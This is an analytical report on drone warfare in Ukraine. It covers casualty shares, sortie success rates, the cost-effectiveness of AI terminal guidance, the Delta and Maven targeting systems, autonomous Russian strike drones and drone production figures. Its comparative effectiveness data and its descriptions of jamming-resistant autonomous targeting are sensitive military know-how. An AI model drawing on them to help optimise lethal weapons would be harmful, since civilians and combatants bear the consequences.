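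Medical evidence from the Ukrainian side of the front provides a partial check, because doctors see wounds whether or not anyone filmed the attack. According to mid-2025 data cited by the Institute for the Study of War, one medical facility near Pokrovsk attributed 70 per cent of injuries among soldiers and civilians to FPV attacks along highways. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (Fried 2025), a Hudson Institute memo, puts drones' share of combat losses at up to 75 per cent on both sides. Jajcay, who is not a drone enthusiast, thinks 60 to 70 per cent is probably about right. It is therefore safe to say that drones cause most casualties. Their share may have risen since, but the figures above 90 per cent come from Ukrainian sources, including a defence source who told Burke (2026, *August in Ukraine*) that drones caused 97.8 per cent of Russian casualties.

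### How often the drones work

By Jajcay's own count, the drone hit its intended target and exploded on 43 per cent of his team's sorties. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent of sorties. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them taking off, and few could fly at night, in a region where winter darkness lasts 14 hours. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukrainian sources usually put FPV effectiveness between 20 and 50 per cent, so his team was not unusual. Optical fibre solves the jamming problem, but Army Technology reports that fibre-guided drones miss as much as 80 per cent of the time.

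An FPV drone sortie cost about $500, so at a 43 per cent hit rate each hit cost about $1,160. A mortar crew could fire at least eleven shells for the same money, since a shell costs less than $100. The crew could also respond in under five minutes, compared with about fifteen for the drone team. Jajcay, in *From the Frontline I'd Rather Have a Mortar Than a Drone*, acknowledges that mortars have trouble hitting moving vehicles and people inside bunkers. But by his count, fewer than 10 per cent of missions succeeded at a task that only an FPV drone could have carried out.

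His figures come from one team flying radio-controlled drones, and conditions have changed since. He could not remember hitting any target outside mortar range, but the danger zone now extends well beyond it. His comparison with mortars is stronger near the front line than on the supply roads, where drones have done some of their most important work.

The average drone does not seem to be much deadlier than the average shell. Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, calculated in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn’t revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) that Ukrainian artillery, with drones to find its targets, had inflicted about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds. Artillery inflicted about three per hundred rounds in the Second World War and two in the First. Ukraine is thought to have built four to five million drones in 2025, and it counted 240,000 Russian casualties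 from drone strikes, or five to six per hundred drones. The comparison is rough because some of those drones were for surveillance, many attacked equipment, and Biddle had to assume that artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties. Drones matter so much because Ukraine could build millions of them when it was short of shells, and because a small team can use them to find and hit one person many kilometres away.

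### What mines, artillery and infantry still do

Drones also benefit from what other weapons do to the enemy. Justin Bronk, an air-power researcher, points out in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* that Russian troops have to deal with drones while minefields limit their routes and artillery, missiles and glide bombs force them to disperse. If an army bought drones in place of those weapons, he argues, the Russians would find it much easier to protect themselves. Layton Mandle's essay for the US Army War College, *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, uses evidence up to about the end of 2024. It cites reports that most FPV strikes on armour hit vehicles that mines or missiles had already stopped, and that FPV drones had destroyed only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles.

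Artillery can fire at night, in fog and through jamming. One Ukrainian officer told Burke that drones have narrow windows of use, while "artillery works all the time". Artillery can also suppress infantry, which a single drone with a charge of a kilogram or so cannot do for long. According to Bronk, many Ukrainian commanders still value anti-tank missiles and guided anti-tank shells when Russian vehicles threaten to break through, because these weapons respond faster and stop vehicles more reliably than FPV drones. FPV drones are better suited to wearing down a nearly static enemy, when a ten-minute delay matters less.

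Infantry remain necessary to hold ground, and drones have only partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of them. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how machines increasingly hold the Ukrainian front line. Watling credits Ukraine's "wall of drones" with creating a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukraine can systematically attack Russian forces. But he also finds that Ukraine has used drones to cover for weak recruitment, which left gaps that Russian infiltrators now exploit. Ukraine's dependence on drones also let Russian forces concentrate on finding and killing drone crews, whose casualties rose through the spring and summer of 2025.

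Tanks are less obsolete than their current use suggests. Experts told Burke that a modern tank can take ten to twenty FPV hits before it stops being effective in combat. In March 2026 Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in the south, an operation that the Institute for the Study of War says would have been impossible a year earlier. Ukrainian commanders had prepared the attack by striking Russian supply routes and air defences and gaining local control of low-altitude airspace. Watling describes the better Ukrainian units working in a similar way, isolating a small sector, wearing down its defenders and then clearing it, usually over five to ten days. Neither army has yet turned such attacks into a breakthrough.

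### Revolution or evolution

Military theorists reserve the term "revolution in military affairs" for rare cases. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* sets out the usual test, which requires a new technology, new ways of fighting with it and new organisations to do so. The strategist Andrew Krepinevich counts only ten revolutions since the fourteenth century. Many supposed revolutions turn out not to be, and in 2004 Biddle listed dynamite, the machine gun and the atom bomb among them.

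Zagorodnyuk uses a stricter test, under which a technology is revolutionary only if it makes established doctrine unreliable. By that standard railways and the telegraph do not qualify, because they transformed supply and command but left battlefield doctrine largely intact. He thinks drones do qualify, because they have undermined the doctrine of concentrated attack with control of the air. Ukraine trained for that kind of offensive in 2023, and it failed. He does not claim that drones make other weapons redundant, and he accepts that the defender's present advantage may not last.

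Biddle argues against a revolution in warfare by comparing loss rates in Ukraine with those of earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their tanks by August 2023. Germany lost 113 per cent of its starting tank force in 1943, counting replacements, and Britain lost 98 per cent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, yet few people concluded that the tank was obsolete. Biddle argues that armies adapt by dispersing, digging in and hiding, so new weapons kill far fewer people than they could in theory.

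Biddle's account of adaptation has held up better than his use of tank losses. A loss rate is informative only while commanders keep sending tanks forward. By 2026 Russia had parked most of its armoured vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press, so a low loss rate could mean that tanks had become safer or that they had become too vulnerable to use. Dispersal keeps soldiers alive but stops them gathering in the numbers needed to break through. Biddle and Zagorodnyuk describe much the same behaviour, but Biddle sees it as the remedy for a new weapon and Zagorodnyuk as the damage the weapon has done.

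*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study of the war up to August 2023 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was also sceptical. It found that drones were most useful for spotting targets, that artillery still dominated the fighting, and that neither side had gained a decisive edge because each quickly copied the other. The casualty figures show that the finding about artillery is now out of date. The finding about copying remains true, although the lead has since changed hands more than once.

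Others judge drones by whether they decide wars. Fried calls them a tactical revolution without strategic effect, because territory, industry, alliances and political will still settle the outcome. Mandle reached a similar conclusion, partly because he expected the larger Russian army to outlast Ukraine and win peace terms favouring Moscow in 2025. That did not happen, and Russia has since lost ground in several months of 2026. Drones alone do not explain Ukraine's improvement, which the Institute for the Study of War attributes to several causes, including better planning by Ukrainian headquarters. In The New York Times' *Russia Is Showing Signs of Weakness in Ukraine. So It Hits Harder* (2026), Watling observes that Russian combat performance was waning while drone strikes and shelling stayed constant.

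Badly trained troops may also make drones look more dominant than they are. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) borrow the historian Jeremy Black's argument that medieval cavalry seemed supreme because the infantry facing it was bad. The comparison fits Russia fairly well. Watling found that Russia relies on barely trained infantry to advance and fails to exploit the openings its drones and guns create. A better army might move through the same zone with fewer losses, though the few Ukrainian units that have done so needed days of preparation for each small sector. This gives planners more reason to revise their assumptions about attack than to abandon attack altogether.

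### A poor country's air power?

Zagorodnyuk concedes that Ukraine's drones began as a substitute for the air power it lacked. They also took over from weapons that had served Ukraine well. Bronk notes that in the first two years Ukraine inflicted its worst defeats on Russia with massed artillery, anti-tank missiles and motivated infantry. Ukraine could make drones itself when American political disputes interrupted its supplies.

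Bronk argues that a richer country should attack differently, partly because of price. A guided bomb of the kind NATO air forces use costs $20,000 to $30,000, as much as 40 to 60 FPV drones. One bomb can destroy a warehouse or a command post, and a single jet can deliver several per flight. Bronk cites Israel's 2025 air campaign against Iran, in which small drones helped to open the way but crewed jets and large armed drones did most of the damage. He adds that Russia has the world's most formidable defences against drones, so a NATO army built around drones would be attacking Russia where it is best prepared. His comparison leaves out the cost of the aircraft, and it holds only if the aircraft can get near the target. Bronk thinks European air forces could suppress Russia's air defences, but only with urgent investment.

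The war with Iran supports Zagorodnyuk's reply that wealthy forces must defend against the same weapons. Iranian missiles and drones caused extensive damage to American bases across the Middle East in 2026, despite overwhelming American air power, and the United States sought Ukraine's help against the drones. Burke also cites press reports of a training exercise in Germany in which a battalion of Ukrainian drone operators nearly wiped out an American armoured brigade. An exercise is weak evidence about a real war, but NATO units in the Baltic states have had similar experiences. Even Bronk says that NATO armies should not enter any war with Russia without defences against drones.

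Bronk would use attack drones mainly to help aircraft and artillery. Cheap decoys and jammers can occupy Russian radars and use up interceptors, so that more powerful weapons get through. Ukraine already does something similar. The Institute for the Study of War has collected visual evidence of at least 107 Ukrainian strikes on Russian air defences and radars between November 2025 and May 2026. Those strikes let Ukraine send more and larger drones deeper into Russian-held territory. A country with a strong air force could send jets through the same gaps, provided its own troops and airbases survived the enemy's drones in the meantime.

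## What AI adds to a drone and to a command network

Most drones at the front still depend on an unbroken link to a pilot. Jamming often cuts that link, so both armies want software that can do part of the pilot's work. Headquarters receive more video, sound and text than their staff can go through. AI helps with both problems. Its benefit on the drone is large and fairly easy to estimate, but much of what people credit to AI in the command network comes from connecting the data.

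### Finding the way without satellites

A drone normally works out its position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. It can navigate by camera instead. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes how, drawing on dozens of interviews that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. An onboard computer compares the camera picture with satellite images and terrain data loaded before take-off, estimates where the drone is, and corrects its course. Some drones instead use visual odometry, which tracks how the ground shifts between video frames to calculate how far the drone has moved. This needs no stored map, but small errors add up over a long flight.

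People still choose the target and plan the route. Ukraine's Lyutyi long-range drone, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself. One operator told CSIS that analysts he does not know write him a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, and that he flies the final approach mostly by hand.

Visual navigation fails when the camera cannot see the ground or the ground no longer looks like the stored images. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper that draws on his service as an Army aviation officer, adds that visual navigation works best at high altitude, where satellite images are plentiful for reference. An FPV drone flying just above the treetops has no comparable set of images. The best systems combine several types of sensor, but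 each one adds weight and uses power. A large reconnaissance drone can carry them. In 2024 an American V-BAT, which stays in the air for 8 to 10 hours, flew 95 kilometres into contested territory despite jamming, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back its coordinates for a rocket strike.

### Recognising a target

Automatic target recognition software searches frames from an ordinary or infrared camera for patterns it has learned from labelled images. It marks an object on the pilot's screen, labels it as a truck or a tank, for example, and follows it as it moves. The pilot then decides whether to attack. According to CSIS, the software's range in combat has grown from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre, and to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions.

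The software's accuracy depends on its training examples. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, now part of Ukraine's defence ministry, trained models on footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns. When the Russians withdrew from the north and the fighting settled along a front, the columns disappeared and the models lost much of their value. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appear at different sizes and angles. It found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. It tests them on separate images of vehicles under netting, in bushes and in unusual colours.

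A small drone has little room for a computer or the battery to run it. Steckler reports that the best detection models that can run on such hardware perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Fog, rain and darkness reduce performance further.

CSIS reports that recognition software can spot decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles to recognition. Both can be true, because a model can learn to recognise the decoys it has seen, and the enemy can then build different ones. American marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes.

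Identifying an object is also easier than judging whether to attack it. Steckler notes that a drone acting alone would have to distinguish a working vehicle from a wreck and a soldier from a civilian. On a front covered with wrecks, software that cannot recognise them will waste many drones attacking them.

### Steering the last stretch

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its terminal guidance to CSIS on a moving truck. The pilot picked out the truck and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took control. One algorithm followed the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline.

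Onboard software helps even where nobody is jamming, because video delay and a lost radio link don't affect it. CSIS puts the delay between the camera and the pilot's screen at two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres. Hills and buildings can also cut the radio link as the drone descends.

AI guidance does not aim as well as a good pilot. Ukrainian crews speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily where the armour is thinnest. The pilot can make small corrections while the link holds, but if it is lost, nobody can call off the attack, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

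### What an arrival costs

CSIS found that autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Dividing the price of a drone by this share gives the cost per drone that reaches its target.

If a $350 drone arrives 15 per cent of the time, its owner must launch an average of 6.7 drones for each arrival, at a cost of $2,333. Steckler reports that The Fourth Law provides guidance modules at $300 each. Adding a module raises the drone's cost to $650, but if 75 per cent then arrive, each arrival takes an average of 1.3 launches and costs $867.

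| Pilot and drone | Price | Share arriving | Launches per arrival | Cost per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, no module | $350 | 15% | 6.7 | $2,333 |
| Skilled pilot, no module | $350 | 30% | 3.3 | $1,167 |
| Very skilled pilot, no module | $350 | 50% | 2.0 | $700 |
| Any pilot, $300 module | $650 | 75% | 1.3 | $867 |

For the average pilot, the module would save money at any price below $1,400. It would save less for highly skilled pilots, who CSIS's interviewees said reach their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Above about 40 per cent, the plain drone costs less per target reached. An army with a limited supply of modules would therefore save most by giving them to its newest pilots.

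The module also saves pilots' time, which may matter more than money to a country short of soldiers. A crew that can fly ten sorties a day would reach the target 1.5 times without the module and 7.5 times with it. Under Lanchester's square law, making each crew five times as effective has the same effect as having 2.2 times as many crews. If the crews stay hidden and the enemy can only shell the area, it has the same effect as having five times as many.

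CSIS's figures come from interviews rather than a controlled comparison. People in several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell guidance systems. Jajcay's record allows a rough check. His team hit its target on 43 per cent of sorties and lost 31 per cent to jamming, so its hit rate would have been 74 per cent if guidance had brought every jammed drone to a target. The actual gain would have been smaller, since some drones lose their link before the pilot has found anything to attack. The 70–80 per cent figure therefore looks plausible for a competent crew with reliable drones, but high as an average for a whole army.

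The calculation is also based on arrivals rather than destroyed targets. A guided drone's cost advantage would shrink if it did less damage on arrival because it struck the wrong part of a vehicle, and would disappear if guided arrivals disabled their targets less than 37 per cent as often as arrivals flown by a pilot. Nobody has published the records needed to settle this, but the shortfall would have to be large to reverse the result.

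### Coordinating groups of drones

In a true swarm, drones share their positions and what they see, and software divides the targets or search areas among them. A person sets the goal, and the group adjusts when it loses members or finds something new. In 2025 CSIS found only small experiments of this kind in Ukraine. Steckler reports that such groups still operate under at least one pilot's control, and that in January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated". His company sells drone autonomy, so he had little reason to understate progress.

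Swarms are difficult partly because the drones have to communicate, which gives the enemy new links to jam, whereas terminal guidance makes a drone less dependent on radio. The drones also need enough computing power to plan together, and they barely have enough to recognise a truck.

People currently do most of the coordination. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The attack succeeded, but operators controlled the machines remotely. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Bondar and Matt Mande, estimates that a single FPV strike typically occupies three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. Automating the final approach frees just one of them for a few seconds.

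### Delta and the case for data before AI

Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026), argues that AI has contributed less to Ukraine's successes than the country's work to connect its systems and data. He reasons that a machine learning model needs large amounts of good data for training and a steady supply once deployed, so it can only use the output of systems that are already connected. Ukraine's forces are decentralised and their units buy and modify their own equipment, so even routine data feeds can be unreliable.

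Sylvia's clearest example is Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret for shooting down drones. In theory it can find and engage a drone by itself, but technicians and users told him that this mode was immature and largely ineffective because they lacked good training data. Remote operators therefore aim the turret manually. He expects this to continue for some time because Russia keeps changing the drones the turret would have to recognise.

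The Delta system began as a map made by volunteers. Its developers added functions as units asked for them, including live video, secure messaging and a way to tell friendly drones from hostile ones. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, which would be very hard to manage without a shared system. Sylvia explains that most of Delta runs on large commercial data centres outside Ukraine, where Russian missiles cannot easily reach it. Applications that need a very quick response run on local machines. Soldiers with a reasonable connection can open Delta in a web browser.

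AI plays a supporting role in this network. Software ranks live video streams by how much is happening in them, so analysts can skip drones filming empty fields. People still do most of the identifying and logging of what the videos show. Another program, Griselda, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and picks out names and places. Its founder estimates that it cuts the labour involved by 99 per cent.

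Ukraine's Zvook acoustic sensors are an example of AI working well. Each station costs about $500 and listens for aircraft through a microphone and a curved mirror. The software distinguishes a drone from a helicopter, a cruise missile or a passing car, and usually puts the detection on Delta's map within 12 seconds. Only 1.6 per cent of its detections are false. When Russia introduces a new drone, the team needs about a week to record enough examples and retrain the model. Zvook's success supports Sylvia's argument because the system has one narrow task, abundant data and a network ready to use its results, whereas Sky Sentinel has a harder task and too little data, and a mistake means missing the drone.

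Connection without AI has limits too. Delta receives tens of terabytes of data a day, far more than people could watch or read. Bondar and Mande agree with Sylvia that the software linking a force matters more than the individual drone, and they note that Russia is hurrying to build an equivalent called Svod. But they want AI at the core of such software and expect it eventually to choose targets and weapons. Sylvia is describing what has worked so far, and the evidence favours him on that. Planning tools have helped Ukrainian staffs only where they had enough data, enough training and a capable enough model, a combination he finds rare. Bondar and Mande may still prove right about the longer term, but a force that buys AI before connecting its data will have little data for the AI to use.

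### The drones over Kyiv

Russia's recent attacks on Ukrainian cities are the best evidence that AI on a drone can matter a great deal without a network behind it. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using computers that cost about $100. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against the city in daylight over 48 hours. He believes Russia is using Kyiv as a test range and collecting damage reports from videos residents post online. The daytime raids give his theory some support, since these drones are more effective at night, but raids by day also frighten more people, which could also explain the timing.

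Jamming does not stop such a drone. In a Financial Times report of 3 December, relayed in the Ukrainian press, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, explained that a jammed drone with standard programming keeps searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another algorithm makes it strike wherever it is. In *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026), he said that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them, and that the missiles that work against them are all imported. On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre and killed at least four people. According to *Three days of daylight drones* (Vivdych, 2026), UN monitors ranked the strikes on Kyiv among the most intense since 2022.

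Ukraine still shoots down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, cited in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). At that rate, about a dozen of the drones Luzghin counted would have got through.

A precise hit on a city does not prove that AI was responsible. On 29 September Russian forces released footage of a drone striking a Kyiv business centre, which showed that it was still under control despite the city's jammers. According to Beskrestnov in Moroziuk (2026), *'Very difficult to defeat'*, a second drone circled almost three kilometres up and relayed the signal from a distant pilot, much as a repeater extends Wi-Fi through a house. In March, Kyiv Post carried a report that an AI-guided Lancet drone had reached central Kyiv, but Ukrainian officials then denied that it was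 a Lancet.

Wreckage is better evidence than video of what AI adds to a drone. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones in the attack had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. Ukrainian experts found stored terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone would attack. They believe an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and the software then picked a final target, such as a propane tank. The group of about six drones transmitted no radio signals, so they probably flew to the same place independently rather than coordinating as a swarm.

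These attacks qualify Sylvia's argument but do not overturn it. He assesses what helps an army fight, and an army needs to hit particular vehicles, guns and people while sparing its own. A drone attacking a city has an easier task if the attacker does not mind which building it hits. Recognition errors that would make a weapon useless at the front matter very little to such an attacker over Kyiv. AI has therefore given Russia a way round jamming first in the attacks that require the least judgement.

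### Maven and the speed of target selection

The United States has gone furthest in using AI to choose targets for a large air campaign. Its Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies, takes in imagery and other intelligence and proposes targets for officers to review. The system grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and for most of its history it relied on computer vision, which also lets a drone recognise a truck.

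According to an official of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency cited by Steckler, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Claude, Anthropic's language model, was added and streamlined the operators' work. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets.

That is about 340 targets a day, or 7 per cent of the capacity the official described. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because officers may reject a proposed target or hold it for later. But the gap suggests that by 2026 finding targets no longer limited the campaign. The limit was probably aircraft, munitions and crews, or a shortage of targets worth hitting, and faster software does not relieve any of these.

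The strikes did not bring strategic success either, and Iran was still able to damage American bases. Steckler compares the strikes with the Vietnam War, in which the United States flew hundreds of thousands of attack sorties and counted them as progress but failed to win. A list of destroyed targets does not show whether the enemy has changed its mind or lost the means to go on. Maven can make a sound plan work faster, but it cannot predict whether destroying the next thousand targets will end the war.

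Maven also does less than Delta in one respect. Bondar and Mande point out that it was designed for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or directing thousands of drones through shared airspace. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven the backbone of its plan to connect the American services, but the Army, Navy and Air Force are each still building their own systems.

### Human control over the use of force

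The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but leaves the meaning of "appropriate" largely to commanders. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. Bondar and Mande argue that the new version should cover command software as well as drones, because a program that assigns targets to weapons can make the same lethal decision.

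Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). But Meduza quotes Fedorov, the former defence minister, as saying that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, has described an earlier case near Bakhmut in which ten drones with no link to an operator hit a truck and "a couple of soldiers", though his account is the only evidence for it. States are still negotiating at the United Nations and have not agreed on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

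A person still chooses the target when a drone uses terminal guidance, but for the Zaporizhzhia drone a person chose only the place. A system like Maven is harder to classify because an officer approves every target but may do so too quickly for the approval to mean much. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that this kind of human control is an illusion because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine.

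Whether he is right depends partly on staffing. At 5,000 targets a day, a single reviewer would have 17 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each target would take about 100 people working eight-hour shifts, or seven or eight people at the rate of strikes in Iran. A large military can staff that much checking, but reviewers who see only what the software selected may miss what it left out. An airstrike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers and is under formal investigation. Steckler does not attribute that strike to AI, but it shows how much can depend on checking targets beforehand.

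## Producing drones by the million: factories, parts and pilots

Drones cause most of the casualties at the front partly because Ukraine can lose millions of them a year and build more. Scale in this sense means munitions rather than troops. It requires factories, parts and pilots, and a country can be short of one while it has plenty of the others.

### Counting the drones

Ukraine built 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Serhiy Boev, a deputy defence minister, announced the plan for 7 million in 2026, and later figures are higher. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones that year. In RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* ("Ukraine has made 8–9 million FPV drones this year"), Yehor Firsov,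 a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates output at 8 to 9 million FPV drones, not counting bombers, fixed-wing drones or interceptors.

Russia's FPV industry is about the same size as Ukraine's. Ukraine's General Staff believes that Russia planned to build more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, some 3 million more than in 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence puts the plan at 7.3 million. Both estimates come from Russia's enemy, but Ukraine has little obvious reason to overstate Russian production except when it is asking allies for money.

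Reuters' *Ukraine plans to produce several times more long-range drones in 2027* (2026) reports that Yevhen Khmara, the defence minister, aims to out-produce Russia in FPV drones in 2027. That goal is hard to reconcile with Firsov's estimate, because it would be odd if Ukraine were already well ahead. Firsov may have read the government's figure of 9 million drones of all types as covering only FPV drones, or the ministry may expect Russian output to keep growing. The safest assumption is that each side was building roughly 7 to 9 million a year by late 2026 and that neither had a large lead.

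The budget of 30 billion euros is about $33 billion, or $3,600 a drone, yet a basic FPV drone costs $350 to $500. If 8 million of the 9 million were $500 FPV drones, the other million would cost an average of $29,000 each, which is in the price range of long-range attack drones. Most of the money therefore probably goes on a minority of expensive drones.

*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) describes a rise in purchases rather than production. The ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, a rise of almost 270 per cent. Total output only about doubled, so the agency was probably also taking over purchases that units and volunteers used to make themselves.

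Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) puts Russia's plan for long-range drones in 2026 at about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys, which Ukrainian air defences cannot distinguish from attack drones. That is 164 attack drones a day, a sixth of the 1,000 that Russia has advertised. Decoys make up 45 per cent of the planned total but only 4 per cent of its cost, at about $2,500 each against at least $50,000 for an attack drone. Russia launched a record 8,150 drones of all types in May 2026 and 5,749 in June. Frontliner suggests several possible reasons for the drop, including the need to rebuild stocks, Ukrainian strikes on factories, and trouble getting Chinese components. A single month's launches are a poor guide to output because Russia can save drones for a large attack.

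Ukraine's count of drone strikes provides a rough check on its production figures. Its forces hit more than 257,000 targets with drones in October 2026, about 8,300 a day, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026) ("Defence forces have hit over 2 million enemy targets with drones this year"). If factories were producing 8 to 9 million drones a year, those hits equal 34 to 39 per cent of a month's output, which is within the 20 to 50 per cent that Ukrainian sources usually give for FPV effectiveness. At the 2025 rate of 4 million a year, 77 per cent of all drones built would have had to hit a target. The check is loose because a reusable bomber can score many hits and a surveillance drone scores none, but it supports the claim that output has grown greatly.

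Higher production did not immediately give each unit enough drones. In October 2025 the Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish think tank, estimated that a brigade was using several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. A hundred such brigades would need 3 million a year, fewer than the 4 million drones Ukraine was already building. But some of those were other types of drone, some went to specialised drone units, and some, as Jajcay found, arrived broken.

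### Workshops and state plants

Much of Ukraine's drone industry began in workshops close to the units they supplied. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and volunteers in Kyiv in 2024. One drone instructor described building an FPV drone as "basically advanced Lego". Volunteers soldered the drones by hand in basements and garages, spending up to 45 minutes on each. Many did not charge for their time, so the usual price of about $500 does not include their labour.

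Small workshops are hard for Russia to find and bomb. Soldiers can tell the maker what went wrong, and because the designs are not standardised, they can alter a drone to suit their part of the front. The same instructor acknowledged that garages are slower than factories. Crews, mechanics and software developers also have to cope with hundreds of models, and a workshop that changes its design every few weeks has little time to find faults.

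The combined revenues of Ukraine's drone companies rose from 44 billion hryvnias in 2023 to as much as 100 billion ($2.3 billion) in 2024. The companies still depend mainly on one customer, the Ukrainian state, which caps their profits at 25 per cent of production costs. In late 2025 the state had not yet made large-scale exports possible, so firms could not easily pay for new capacity by selling abroad.

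The state cannot afford to use all the existing production capacity. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) values annual capacity for long-range weapons at about $25 billion, three quarters of what the government allocated for all drones. Khmara wants to build several times as many long-range drones in 2027, but 40 billion euros of that year's 150-billion-euro war budget had no funding when he spoke. He expected an EU loan to cover 25 billion of it. Ukraine's allies also disagree about what to build. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*, reports that Washington asked Kyiv to put front-line defence and mid-range strikes first. Some of the delay is administrative. In October, Ukraine had not yet used 15.4 billion euros of the EU defence support available to it until the end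 of 2026.

Russia has done best with products it can standardise. It bought Shahed drones and the technology to make them from Iran in 2022 and now mass-produces its own version at the Alabuga special economic zone in Tatarstan. Ukraine had no single programme for long-range drones and at first lagged behind, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). Central direction let Russia commit money and workers to one design for years. Steckler reports that Russia coerced some of these workers, young African women, into assembling drones.

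A large plant is easier to find than a garage, and Ukraine has been attacking Russian arms factories. Switching to a new model can also interrupt production. Frontliner gives Russia's conversion of assembly lines to jet-powered models as another possible reason for the June drop in launches. Russian designs can also be expensive. The Lancet X-51 attack drone costs about $68,000, while the Hornet, developed by an American-owned company and used by Ukraine, has a similar range and warhead and costs about $5,000.

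Euromaidan Press describes Ukraine as leading in innovation for most of the war, and Russia in scaling and standardisation. By 2026 the contrast had weakened, as Ukraine had matched Russia's FPV output while keeping its industry dispersed, and Russia had set up a specialist unit, Rubikon, to develop drone warfare. Dispersed production evidently suits small drones made from commercial parts. The case for one large plant is stronger for a weapon that needs an engine, a large airframe and a warhead of 50 kilograms or more.

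### Where the parts come from

Workshops that solder drones assemble parts made elsewhere, usually in China. Ukrainian manufacturers supplied 70 per cent of the drone control links the country needed in 2025 and 55 per cent of the analogue video transmitters, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research organisation cited by Euromaidan Press. They supplied only 25 per cent of the flight controllers (the circuit boards that keep a drone stable) and 14 per cent of the thermal cameras and electric motors.

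The scarcest part limits how many drones a country can build. Without imported motors, and not counting stocks, Ukraine could have built 560,000 drones in 2025, which is 14 per cent of its actual output and fewer than it made in 2023. It could look for motors in other countries, but a supplier able to replace several million a year would take time to emerge. Russia depends on Chinese parts as well, and it gets the small Nvidia computers for its more autonomous drones through grey-market dealers.

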